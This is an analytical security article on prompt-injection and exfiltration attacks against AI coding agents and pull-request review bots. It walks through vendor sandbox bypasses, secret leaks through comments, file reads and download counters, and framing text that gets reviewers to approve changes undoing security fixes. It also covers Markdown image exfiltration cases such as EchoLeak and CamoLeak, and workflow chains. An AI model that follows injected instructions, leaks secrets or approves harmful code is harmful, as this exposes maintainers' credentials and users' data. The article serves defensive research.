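Microsoft's security researchers found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, a related Anthropic product, that an attacker could exploit without making the agent run commands. Anthropic had anticipated attacks that used commands, so when outsiders could trigger the agent, its command tool ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the workflow's secrets removed. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, where the secrets were still present. That tool could open a special system file that exposes a running process's environment variables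 as text.

In Microsoft's lab test, the agent read that file and obtained the workflow's Anthropic key. Microsoft lists three ways an attacker could have received the key: a comment, a request to an outside server, or the workflow's log if the project had turned on full output. Microsoft's published evidence comes from the log and a transcript of the session, so it doesn't show the key leaving through a comment. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released a version that refuses to open several sensitive system files, and Microsoft published the finding in June.

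An agent that can read a key and post a public comment can leak the key without any other tool. An operator could easily regard a tool that only reads files as harmless, and in this product Anthropic had protected commands more strongly than file reading. The review bot also has a file-reading tool, but the list of tools in its configuration does not show whether that tool could reach anything beyond the two repositories.

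By default, only users with write access to a repository can start Claude Code's action, as GMO Flatt Security explains. For the test, Microsoft had allowed other users to start it. A project that keeps the default is safer, but a maintainer may still start the agent on a page that contains a stranger's text.

GitHub (2025) scans agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets, but a scanner that looks for known patterns can miss a secret that the agent has re-encoded. It can also miss private data that has no such pattern, such as a customer's name.

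### Two safe decisions that leak together

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, published findings in late July 2026 on why checks on individual tools miss these leaks. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories with default settings, so that vendors could not blame the results on careless customers.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a pull request that contains what looks like a tidy bug report. The agent takes some commands from the description, the software approves them because they seem safe, and the agent posts the output in the discussion by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security, but together they leak secrets.

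The same thing can happen with the review bot, even though it runs no commands. Suppose the company's security team examines the bot's tools one at a time. Reading a private file changes nothing, so the team approves it. Posting a comment runs no code and touches no secrets, so the team approves that too. Each approval is reasonable for the tool by itself, but the team would find the leak only by asking where the file's contents can go next, which secrecy labels are meant to track. Meged advises tracing every path by which an agent's output reaches a later stage with different privileges, and asking whether anything on that path gets published.

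*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) outlines how Meged tested Claude Code's GitHub Action in three rounds, finding a new weakness each time Anthropic fixed the last one. In the first round, the software approved a command as harmless and ran it, but the command had a second meaning that let Meged run his own code. After Anthropic removed the agent's general access to commands, Meged extracted secrets with commands that the software approved automatically because they only read data.

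In the last round, the agent leaked the secrets through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It could fetch pages from certain approved sites without asking, and anyone can see how often people have downloaded a model. Meged says that by then the agent was writing nothing, leaving nothing in the logs and making no connection to any server of his. An operator who looks only for tools that write would have missed this output.

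The other two vendors' flaws did not involve comments. Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. Google rated the flaw 10, the maximum CVSS score, and redesigned how the product decides what to trust.

OpenAI's Codex ran in two stages that shared a folder. The first stage read text from strangers, and the second had more authority. An attacker could make the first stage leave a file of instructions in the folder, which the second stage then loaded as trusted. OpenAI has since split the work into isolated jobs. A review bot could have the same flaw if a company splits it into one agent that reads pull requests and another that reads private code. If the agents share files, a stranger's text can still reach the agent that can read the private code.

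The vendors have confirmed much of this. SecurityBrief US quotes Anthropic's analysis that the exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets", and reports that Google gave "supply chain compromises" as the possible impact. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. Meged thinks the underlying weakness remains, because a different handoff failed each time and paying a reward for each bug encourages vendors to treat every report as an isolated case. His three rounds with Anthropic support that view but do not prove that a fourth attack would work today. Neither Help Net Security nor Witts explains who triggered the agent, so it is also unclear how his results fit with the default rule about write access.

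### The cases compared

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and none is a known criminal theft. In the table, "claimed" marks a statement by the researchers that the vendor has not publicly confirmed.

| Case | What was blocked | What stayed open | What left | What the vendor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost, GitHub Agentic Workflows | Unrestricted internet access; the model also refused the plain request | Reading across the organisation's repositories; a public comment | The README of a private test repository (claimed) | No code fix reported; no documentation note as of July 2026 (claimed) |
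| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review | No limits on the agent's tools | Commands; a public comment; the log | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | Blocked one command and expanded the documentation; the attack still works in principle (claimed) |
| Comment and Control, Gemini CLI Action | Some requests, through the model's guardrails | The agent's tools; a public reply on the issue | A Gemini key | Added protective text to the agent's instructions (claimed) |
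| Comment and Control, Copilot agent | Sensitive values in the command environment; recognisable secrets; most internet access | Commands; a commit in a pull request | Four credentials | No specific fix reported; GitHub is exploring further restrictions |
| Microsoft, Claude Code's GitHub Action | Secrets in the command sandbox | File reading outside the sandbox; a comment, the web or the log, depending on settings | An Anthropic key, in a lab test; the comment route is claimed | Blocked access to sensitive system files |
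| Novee, Claude Code's GitHub Action | Commands that failed the safety checks, and later general command access | Automatically approved reads; published output; approved websites | Workflow secrets, in the last round through download counters (claimed) | Patched after each round |
| Novee, Gemini CLI | Secrets in the process that ran commands | Access to the parent process, which still held them | Secrets within the agent's reach (claimed) | Redesigned how the product decides what to trust |
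| Novee, Codex | Changes to a list of protected files | A folder shared by two stages | No private data reported; the attacker's instructions reached the stage with more authority (claimed) | Split the work into isolated jobs |

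## How a pull request steers the reviewer's verdict

In the running example, a stranger who wants bad code merged needs the bot to post an all-clear on a change that removes a permission check. They don't need private data for this, and they can try two routes.

On the instruction route, the attacker puts a command in the pull request and the model follows it. The framing route relies instead on a reassuring description, such as one that says a deleted check duplicated another. Software that searches for hidden commands won't catch this, because the description contains no command and resembles what honest contributors write every day.

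Both routes can change a review in the same four ways:

| Effect on the review | By instruction | By framing |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a sentence | The bot posts a remark or link that the attacker dictated | The bot repeats the contributor's unproven claim as its own finding |
| Suppresses a finding | The bot notices the missing check and leaves it out of the comment | The bot notices the missing check and decides that it is harmless |
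| Invents a finding | The bot reports a made-up flaw in somebody else's pull request | Alarming remarks in the discussion make the bot suspicious of sound code |
| Changes the verdict | The bot recommends merging because the attacker told it to | The bot recommends merging because it accepts the attacker's explanation |

Training a model to ignore strangers' commands helps with the middle column, but much less with the right-hand one.

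### Instructions that change only the text

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether the user can see the injected text, whether it persists in the agent's memory, and what effect the attacker intends. In "tool-selection manipulation", the attacker tries to add, remove, replace or reorder the agent's actions. In "content-only manipulation", the actions stay the same and the attacker changes only the details passed to a tool or the wording of the answer. For example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and an instruction hidden in the invoice makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500.

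The false all-clear is a content-only attack, which is why checks on tool calls would probably miss it.

The leaked customer name is harder to classify. If the bot would have read the server's configuration anyway, the attacker changed only the comment. If the attacker got the bot to open a file it would not otherwise have read, the attack also changed the bot's actions, and software with a list of the files the review needed might have stopped it.

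Attacks also differ in whether the attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task. An attack that changes only what the agent writes and still completes the task evades checks on actions and task completion. An example is a careful, accurate review with one extra sentence about Halden Bank. The false all-clear gives the maintainers a wrong answer, so a check on the task could catch it in principle, but somebody would have to review the code again to know the answer was wrong.

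Two of the six publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues classify are content-only. In one, a command-line assistant produced only text, but the Mac's terminal program interpreted part of it and sent customer data out in a network request. Benchmarks cover this kind of attack less well than attacks on actions. Across the nine benchmarks in the study, 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties had no test case.

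An attack on actions can also leave the agent's answer looking normal. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide successful injections into "overt" ones, which the agent's final answer reveals, and "covert" ones, which it doesn't. The usual attack success rate is the sum of the two:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on AgentDojo. In 67.70% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's, while in 70.92% of the overt cases it stopped straight after the attacker's task. They attribute the difference to the agent's final answer, which tends to summarise whatever the agent did last. An attack they designed to stay hidden raised the covert success rate by 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points over the strongest existing attack, depending on the model.

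Their covert attacks hide an extra action, such as a changed password, and a bot that can only comment has very few actions to hide. If the bot opens a private file but never mentions it, nothing has leaked. Still, a maintainer can't treat a sensible, on-topic answer as evidence that the agent followed only the maintainer's instructions, because the false all-clear also looks sensible and is itself the harm.

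Neither team measured how often an injected instruction changes a code review's verdict. The best measurements of changed verdicts come from research on framing.

### The same files under five framings

Alexopoulos and colleagues first ran a test without pull requests. They gave six models 497 files from open-source projects and asked whether each file was vulnerable. Of these, 247 contained a publicly known vulnerability and 250 were patched versions. The median patch changed five lines and the median file was 707 lines long, so a model had to notice a small difference.

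Each model reviewed every file under five framings. One was neutral, and the other four suggested, weakly or strongly, that the code had a bug or was free of bugs. The strong versions asserted that a specific type of vulnerability was present or absent. This made 6 × 5 × 497 = 14,910 queries.

The table shows the percentage of files each model flagged as vulnerable. The "gap" is the flag rate on vulnerable files minus the rate on patched ones, in percentage points.

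| Model | Neutral: vulnerable | Neutral: patched | Gap | Strong "bug-free": vulnerable | Strong "bug-free": patched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 2.7 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 1.6 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 54.9 | 20.6 |
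| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 7.7 | 88.8 | 71.2 | 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's drop from 240 detections to 9 on vulnerable files overstates how much ability it lost. Under neutral wording, it flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files but also 96.8% of the patched ones. If half the files are vulnerable, the chance that a flagged file is vulnerable is 97.2 / (97.2 + 96.8), or 50.1%. The model's flags were therefore almost uninformative even before anyone tried to mislead it.

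Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly better. The same calculation gives 52.1% under neutral wording and 55.5% under the strong "bug-free" wording.

Milder reassurance lowered detection rates by less than two points for four of the six models, but by 53.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Suggesting that a bug was present made little difference to most models, because they were already flagging nearly everything.

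### A shifted threshold or lost discrimination

These results have two possible explanations. Suppose a model gives each file a suspicion score and flags every file above some threshold. Reassuring words might raise the threshold, so the model flags fewer files, both vulnerable and patched. Or they might damage discrimination, the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from patched code, which would shrink the gap between the rates at which it flags each.

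In the table, both rates fell and the gap grew for all six models. This fits a shifted threshold. The test provides no evidence that reassurance reduced the models' discrimination, partly because they showed so little of it under neutral wording.

However, the wider gap doesn't prove that reassurance improves a reviewer. When a model flags almost every file, both rates are close to 100%, so the gap between them has to be small. Raising the threshold for flagging may just reveal a difference that already existed.

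Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' stated reasons for each detection on a vulnerable file with the actual fix. Under neutral wording, Opus 4.5 named the real vulnerability in 54.0% of its detections and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. Under the strong "bug-free" wording, those shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplied by the number of detections, these shares give about 128 real vulnerabilities found by Opus under neutral wording and 135 under "bug-free" wording, and about 102 and 109 for Sonnet. The detections these two models lost were therefore mostly cases where they had flagged a vulnerable file for the wrong reason.

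The weaker models lost real findings. GPT-4o-mini was right about 8 of its 9 remaining detections, but it missed 239 vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V3 correctly reported one website flaw under neutral wording but missed it when the prompt described the code as secure. A higher threshold for reporting flaws can help an attacker as much as a reduced ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code, because the attacker needs only one particular flaw to go unreported.

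The flags on patched files also overstate the false alarms. The researchers checked a sample of 240 and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the vulnerability under study. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If that sample is typical, its true false-alarm rate under neutral wording was nearer 37% than 88%. (The models may have seen some of the later fixes in training.)

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found the same pattern with different models and a larger range of framings. They tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2) and five open ones (DeepSeek V3.1, LLaMA 3.3, LLaMA 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen3 Coder Next). For each piece of code, they varied one of three things around it:

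- who had supposedly written it;
- how the prompt described the task or its consequences;
- what an earlier security check had supposedly found.

Each cue came in a reassuring and an alarming version. The researchers divided the difference in detection rate between the two versions by the model's neutral detection rate. On average, the description of the task had the largest effect, at 33.2%, followed by the earlier check at 23.5% and the author at 18.4%.

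They measured false alarms on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their 435 harmless counterparts. Across 48 combinations of model and framing, they fitted a line relating the change in false alarms to the change in detections. The slope was 0.994, with a correlation of 0.965, so each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra percentage point of false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, stayed near one half throughout.

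Some models reacted in the opposite way to what an attacker would expect. GPT-5.2 flagged more code when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author. In nine cases this changed a wrong "safe" verdict to a correct "vulnerable" one, but the model identified the actual vulnerability in only two.

The set-up probably made discrimination look worse than it would be in a good review product. The models received single functions without the rest of the project and had to explain each verdict in at most ten words. A reviewer that can open other files has more evidence to weigh against the description, so the next step is to test whether that evidence keeps the description from swaying the verdict.

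### Undoing old security fixes

Alexopoulos and colleagues then attacked two working review products, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The Claude Code reviews used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers chose 33 vulnerabilities already fixed in 20 open-source projects. For each one, they prepared a pull request that undid the fix. They ran all tests on isolated copies of the projects. The conditions favoured the reviewers, which could search a project's history and find the original fix.

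When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The other four passed without any framing. The one that Claude Code accepted affected only a configuration that the project doesn't recommend. CodeRabbit accepted its three because of a bug in its review pipeline, which the researchers reported to the company.

The researchers next tried fixed templates, in which the attacker appeals to authority, vouches for the code or misdescribes its purpose. Their 264 tests covered every combination of the three for each vulnerability. Of the 29 pull requests that the products had rejected in bare form, the templates got one past CodeRabbit, which then rejected it in all five repeat reviews.

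Templates could even backfire. When the description claimed to add a protection that the code removed, Claude Code rejected the one change it had previously accepted. In other reviews, it treated claims of expertise as a warning sign.

Refined descriptions worked far better. A language model wrote a specific technical argument for each change, and the attacker tested it on a private copy of the reviewer and revised it after each rejection. The first version succeeded in 15 of 33 cases. With revisions, the attack succeeded in 32, including 28 of the 29 that had failed in bare form. Claude Code accepted all 17 of its pull requests within four revisions, while CodeRabbit sometimes took as many as ten. Each revision cost less than $2 on average.

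One of these pull requests removed an authorisation check from strapi. The description contained a supposed mathematical proof that the check made no difference, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. In another project, the message on the original fix had begun with a prominent security warning, but after four revisions the reviewer still accepted the change that undid the fix.

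The only failure involved pgAdmin, a database tool. That change restored a call to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit objected to the call every time. Shahriar and colleagues report a related pattern in their tests of author descriptions, where vulnerabilities that require reasoning about a program's state shifted by 16.97 points on average, compared with 8.58 points for those with a recognisable surface pattern. A missing permission check is much easier to explain away than a dangerous function call, because the reviewer has to work out what the rest of the program does without the check.

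An attack counted as a success in this experiment if the attacker found a description that passed once. When the researchers repeated the reviews five times, Claude Code accepted the same pull requests in 76% of the repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%. An attacker who submitted a tested description to the real project would therefore have roughly those chances of getting it past each reviewer.

Luck doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers resubmitted each rejected bare pull request ten times, Claude Code accepted 7 of 160 and CodeRabbit 11 of 130. Writing new descriptions without seeing any feedback also worked much less often, with acceptance rates of 14% and 4% on the cases that had needed revision.

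### What happened when the metadata was gone

To test whether the text had caused the approvals, Alexopoulos and colleagues removed it, left the working code unchanged, and ran the reviews again.

Removing the description alone restored detection in 16 of the 32 successful attacks, 12 of 17 against Claude Code but only 4 of 15 against CodeRabbit. Removing the commit messages and code comments as well led the products to reject 28 of the 32.

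The remaining four were the same four that had passed with a bare description, so the reviewer had missed them for some reason other than the framing. Removing the metadata restored detection in every case where the framing had caused the miss.

An operator who hides only the pull request's description leaves the attacker free to write in the code comments, which are part of the diff. With CodeRabbit, one attack still worked through the code comments alone, and another through the commit message alone. CodeRabbit accepted a further change partly because the text search it ran to confirm a protection matched words in a comment rather than working code.

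This experiment is strong evidence that the metadata changed the verdicts. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the reviewers are without metadata, because the researchers did not submit a matching set of harmless changes to the two products, and a reviewer that had started rejecting every change would also have rejected those 28. The test also does not measure how much useful context an honest contributor's description provides, which affects whether a project should routinely remove metadata.

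### Which explanations agents accept

An attacker without a copy of the reviewer has to submit a description without testing it first. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested this one-shot attack on eight agents in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed 150 fixes for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and had language models describe each change under 15 framings, which produced 2,250 pull requests. The code change stayed the same across all 15 framings.

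The agents could read files, search the code and inspect commits. Their instructions called for a review but did not mention security. Melo's team squashed the project history so that the agents could not find the original fix by comparing commits.

They measured the rejection rate, which is the share of these harmful pull requests that an agent refused to approve. They also measured the security-reason rate, which counts only the rejections in which the agent identified the security problem, because an agent might reject a dangerous change over its style or a failing feature.

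The main results for each model are below. In a "use-after-free", a program uses memory it has already released, and in an "out-of-bounds read", it reads past the end of a block of memory.

| Agent's model | Rejection rate | Security-reason rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Above about 70% under every framing | Over 80% for SQL and code injection; 30% for use-after-free |
| GPT-5.5 | Above about 70% under every framing | Over 80% for SQL and code injection; 20% for use-after-free |
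| GLM-5 | Above about 70% under every framing | Among the top three for most vulnerability types; below 50% for out-of-bounds reads |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Below 40% under the most effective framings; 80% under emotional appeals | Below 50% for out-of-bounds reads |
| Kimi K2.5 | Below 40% under the most effective framings; 30–40% under dense jargon | Below 50% for out-of-bounds reads |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 40% under the most effective framings | Below 50% for out-of-bounds reads |
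| GPT-5.4-nano | Below 40% under the most effective framings | Below 50% for out-of-bounds reads |
| Grok Code Fast | 10% under emotional appeals | Lowest of the eight overall |

The scoring partly explains the low security-reason rates for memory errors. Agents often described the programming mistake correctly but didn't explain how an attacker could use it. A maintainer who read "this removes the bounds check" would probably have enough reason to stop the merge.

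The most effective framings relied on claims the agent could not check, such as an earlier team approval, an expert's assessment or a requirement of other software. Agents were better at catching claims that the diff contradicted. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected a pull request whose author claimed to have added tests, because the tests were missing, but it accepted the same kind of change when the author cited an earlier decision.

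A third group of claims were about the rest of the repository, such as an assurance that another part of the program already performed the deleted check. Agents could have looked for the other check, but several repeated the explanation in their approval without doing so. A stranger would most naturally use this framing against the running example's bot. The bot has the tools to test such a claim, but whether it would use them depends on the model and its instructions.

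The results for GLM-5 are the clearest evidence that the explanation affected the decision. GLM-5 was most vulnerable to claims of earlier approval. It rejected over 80% of the code changes it had accepted with that claim when the same code was presented with other framings.

The figures depend on how Melo and colleagues filtered the test. They had two small agents, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, review all 2,250 pull requests, and kept only the 1,062 that at least one of them approved. This removed the easy cases and lowered every agent's rejection rate. For example, an agent that rejected 70% of the pull requests they kept and all of those they discarded would have rejected about 86% of the original 2,250.

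The filter particularly affected the results of the two agents that did the filtering. It kept only pull requests that at least one of them had approved, so their rejection rates on these pull requests could not add up to more than 100% in the filtering run. This limit did not apply to the other six agents. Some of the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 may therefore come from the selection rather than the models.

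Filtering also makes it harder to compare framings. Claims of earlier approval passed the filter more often than claims of routine cleanup, so each framing had a different mix of code changes. The GLM-5 comparison avoids most of this problem because it compares verdicts on the same changes under different framings. But each agent reviewed each pull request only once, so some of the reversals will be due to chance.

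The benchmark contains only harmful changes, so an agent that rejected every pull request would score 100%. The security-reason rate partly guards against this, but it can't measure how often an agent reports a nonexistent security problem in a harmless change.

### Why the studies disagree, and how newer models did

Fixed text failed against the two review products but worked well against a simulated scanner that Shahriar and colleagues built. The scanner received a code change with its title, description, author and commit message. The researchers used one fixed set of reassuring metadata and measured how many previously correct detections changed to "safe" verdicts.

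The combined attack suppressed 97.2% of LLaMA 3.3's detections, 45.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 33.1% of GPT-5.2's and 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It required a contributor who could forge the author's identity, an ability the stranger in the running example doesn't need. A reassuring remark in the description alone suppressed 31.7% of GPT-5.2's detections and 33.0% of Sonnet 4.6's.

Telling the model to distrust the metadata had mixed results. The stronger of two warnings cut the combined attack's success rate to 8.9% on GPT-5.2 and 5.9% on Gemini, but the rate rose to 24.5% on Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed on LLaMA 4, at 88.5%.

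The scanner judged functions in isolation, so unlike Claude Code, it couldn't compare the attacker's claims with the rest of the project. Its success rate also counts every correct "vulnerable" verdict, whatever the model's reason. Since false alarms fell along with detections in the main experiment, some of the suppressed detections were probably lucky guesses.

The best evidence on newer reviewers comes from Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. They repeated the earlier framing attacks on 159 vulnerabilities, with reviewers running on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and a working exploit confirmed that the vulnerability was still there.

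| Attack on the reviewer | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description refined after each rejection, following Alexopoulos and colleagues | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Up to five separate framings, following Melo and colleagues | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Misleading security comment inside the code, refined after each rejection | 2 of 159 (1.3%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

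Better models are only one possible cause of the drop from 32 of 33 to 13 of 159. The reviewers in the newer study could run the code and had instructions to inspect every changed part and check security. Its attacker had five rounds instead of an initial attempt and ten revisions, and in the refined-description attack could change only the title and description. Alexopoulos and colleagues had also used commit messages, code comments, and a technique aimed at CodeRabbit's own checks.

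Both newer studies tested GPT-5.5, which allows a limited comparison. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, the model could not run code, its instructions did not mention security, and the test set excluded easy cases. With some framings, GPT-5.5 approved a noticeable share of vulnerable changes. In the other study, where it had code execution and explicit instructions, similar framings succeeded in 2 of 159 cases. A model's set-up can therefore matter a great deal, although the two teams used different vulnerabilities and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

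Gong and colleagues also checked that their reviewers could approve good work. They submitted the genuine fixes for 33 of the vulnerabilities to six reviewer configurations, and all 198 reviews ended in approval. This is encouraging given the earlier flag rates on patched files, but the default reviewer had already approved a vulnerable version in all 33 cases, so these may be changes that reviewers approve easily.

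An attacker who revises the code as well as the text can do better. Attacks that changed only the code succeeded in 20.8% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, caught 18 of the 33 such attacks that had got past Sonnet 5.

The bot in the running example can read the repository but cannot run anything, so it would have to determine by reading whether the permission check exists elsewhere, as the reviewers in the earlier studies did. The evidence suggests that a simple false description would fail more often if the company upgraded the model and told the bot to verify each claim before relying on it. But a stranger who can see the bot's public configuration could still build a similar reviewer and test descriptions on it privately, and the maintainers would see only the version that passed.

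## What happens after the comment is posted

Once the review bot posts its comment, the text reaches people and programs that can do things the bot cannot. A maintainer's browser may contact outside servers when it renders the comment. The comment may also trigger other programs. The bot may save a note about the review and rely on it next month. Maintainers read the comment before deciding whether to merge the code.

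The company chose the bot's permissions by looking at the bot's tools, and a list of tools shows none of these later steps.

### Browsers that fetch images

People and agents usually write comments in Markdown, a simple notation that the hosting site converts into a formatted page. To include a picture, the writer gives its web address, and the reader's browser requests the picture from that address as soon as it displays the page. The server receives the whole address, so an attacker who owns the server and gets an agent to put private data into the address receives that data too. Willison calls this "Markdown exfiltration" in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it.

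The stranger in the running example doesn't need this, because anyone can read the bot's comment. But the company might respond to a leak like GitLost by moving the reviews to a private page that only maintainers can open. That would remove one of the three conditions for a leak, which is that outsiders can read the output. An image would restore that condition, because a maintainer's browser would send the data out when they opened the page, even though the bot has no internet access.

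Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in several widely used assistants that answer in a private window. One is Duo, the assistant on the code-hosting site GitLab. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that Duo followed instructions hidden in descriptions, comments, commit messages and source code. Duo works with the permissions of whoever is asking. In the demonstration, a developer asked an ordinary question about a file in a public project, and the hidden text made Duo look up code changes in a private project that the developer could see. Duo put the changes into an image address, and the developer's browser requested the image.

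Before displaying Duo's answers, GitLab ran them through a standard program that removes dangerous page elements, but that program allows images by default. The page also displayed each answer line by line as Duo wrote it, so the browser could act on the beginning of an answer before the software had processed the end.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats, had a similar flaw called EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Labs exploited the flaw by sending an employee a single email from outside the organisation. The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal documents, followed the instructions in it and put the most sensitive material it had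 into an image address.

The attack got past all four of Microsoft's protections. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The page could load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, but the email contained an instruction not to cite it.

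GitHub handled images more strictly. Its pages load outside images only through GitHub's own proxy, Camo, and only from addresses that GitHub has signed in advance. An agent can't sign a new address while it writes an answer, so it can't put private data into one. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat that used only signed addresses. The researcher prepared one for each character, then hid instructions in a pull request to make Copilot display the images in an order that spelled out the private text. The images were invisible, and anyone who asked Copilot Chat about that pull request could trigger the leak.

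A choice among 64 approved addresses carries 6 bits, by the earlier arithmetic for fixed forms, so 22 images are enough to send a 128-bit key. Signing controls what each request can contain, but an agent that chooses the order and number of requests can still send a message. In the demonstration, the message was the description of an unpublished vulnerability in a private project.

### Fixed, and found again

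The vendors closed all of these routes. The table also includes SearchLeak, a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Case | What the user had to do | What the vendor changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo | Ask Duo about a page with the attacker's text on it | Duo no longer displays images or forms that point outside gitlab.com | Reported in February 2025; the exploit no longer worked when Legit Security published in May |
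| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email | A fix on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 | Public since 11 June 2025; no known exploitation |
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Ask about a pull request with the attacker's text in it | GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat | Found in June 2025; fixed by 14 August, according to GitHub |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link to a Microsoft page | A fix on Microsoft's servers | Mitigated by 4 June 2026; no known exploitation |

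The EchoLeak dates come from Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025), which calls the attack the first prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. The only known theft was a demonstration by researchers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

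Legit Security reports that GitLab confirmed it had dealt with both the display flaw and the prompt injection, while Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* says that GitLab fixed the display flaw "but the risk remains". Techzine's caution seems fair, because the one patch that Legit Security describes only changes what Duo displays. That stops data from leaving by that route, but it wouldn't stop a stranger's text from changing what Duo writes.

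GitHub's fix, turning off images, was the most thorough because it doesn't rely on software recognising a bad address. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub also blocked this use of Camo. However, turning off images doesn't prevent leaks through links, and Legit Security had first demonstrated the leak with a link that the user had to click.

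In July 2025, shortly after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, but such blocking can miss methods that are not yet known. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that led to a genuine Microsoft page and contained a search request, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer that included an image. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the request went through an approved Microsoft service, this time one belonging to the search engine Bing.

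Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels the SearchLeak flaw "critical" but gives it a CVSS base score of 6.5, which is medium. The victim has to click something, which lowers the score. The attacker's text arrives in the link rather than in a document, so SearchLeak is more relevant to display software than to strangers' pull requests.

GitLab and Microsoft both displayed answers before they had finished sanitizing them. Varonis recommends sanitizing text as it is displayed. It also advises operators to review every approved domain that will fetch a URL supplied by someone else, a review that would have caught both Microsoft flaws.

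### Programs that act on a comment

Workflows can start when somebody opens an issue, adds a label or posts a comment. This makes them easy to chain together, and each workflow added to the chain can increase what the comment is able to affect.

Suppose the company sets up a second workflow to save its maintainers time. It adds the label "reviewed" to a small change whenever the bot reports no problems. A third workflow merges small changes that have the label and pass the tests. The review bot's only tool is still the one that posts comments. But a stranger who gets the bot to wrongly report no problems can now get a change into the product without anyone deciding to merge it. The bot in effect has permission to merge, but its configuration doesn't show this.

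The earlier argument that a comment is harmless until a maintainer acts on it holds only if no other workflow reacts to the comment. If one does, the security team has to count that workflow's permissions as the bot's own.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the technical standard for GitHub's agent workflows, mentions one version of this problem, a cascade in which a misused agent exhausts a project's resources by setting off a series of other workflows. It guards against this by limiting the number of operations and the running time. These limits would stop a flood of unwanted jobs, but not the company's chain, which needs only one comment and one merge.

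### How a stranger's text gains authority

A comment can be more dangerous when a second agent reads it than when an ordinary program does, because the agent may follow any instructions it contains. For example, a company might use an agent to fix the problems that the review bot reports. Because strangers can post in the discussion, the company has told this agent to act only on comments from maintainers and the review bot.

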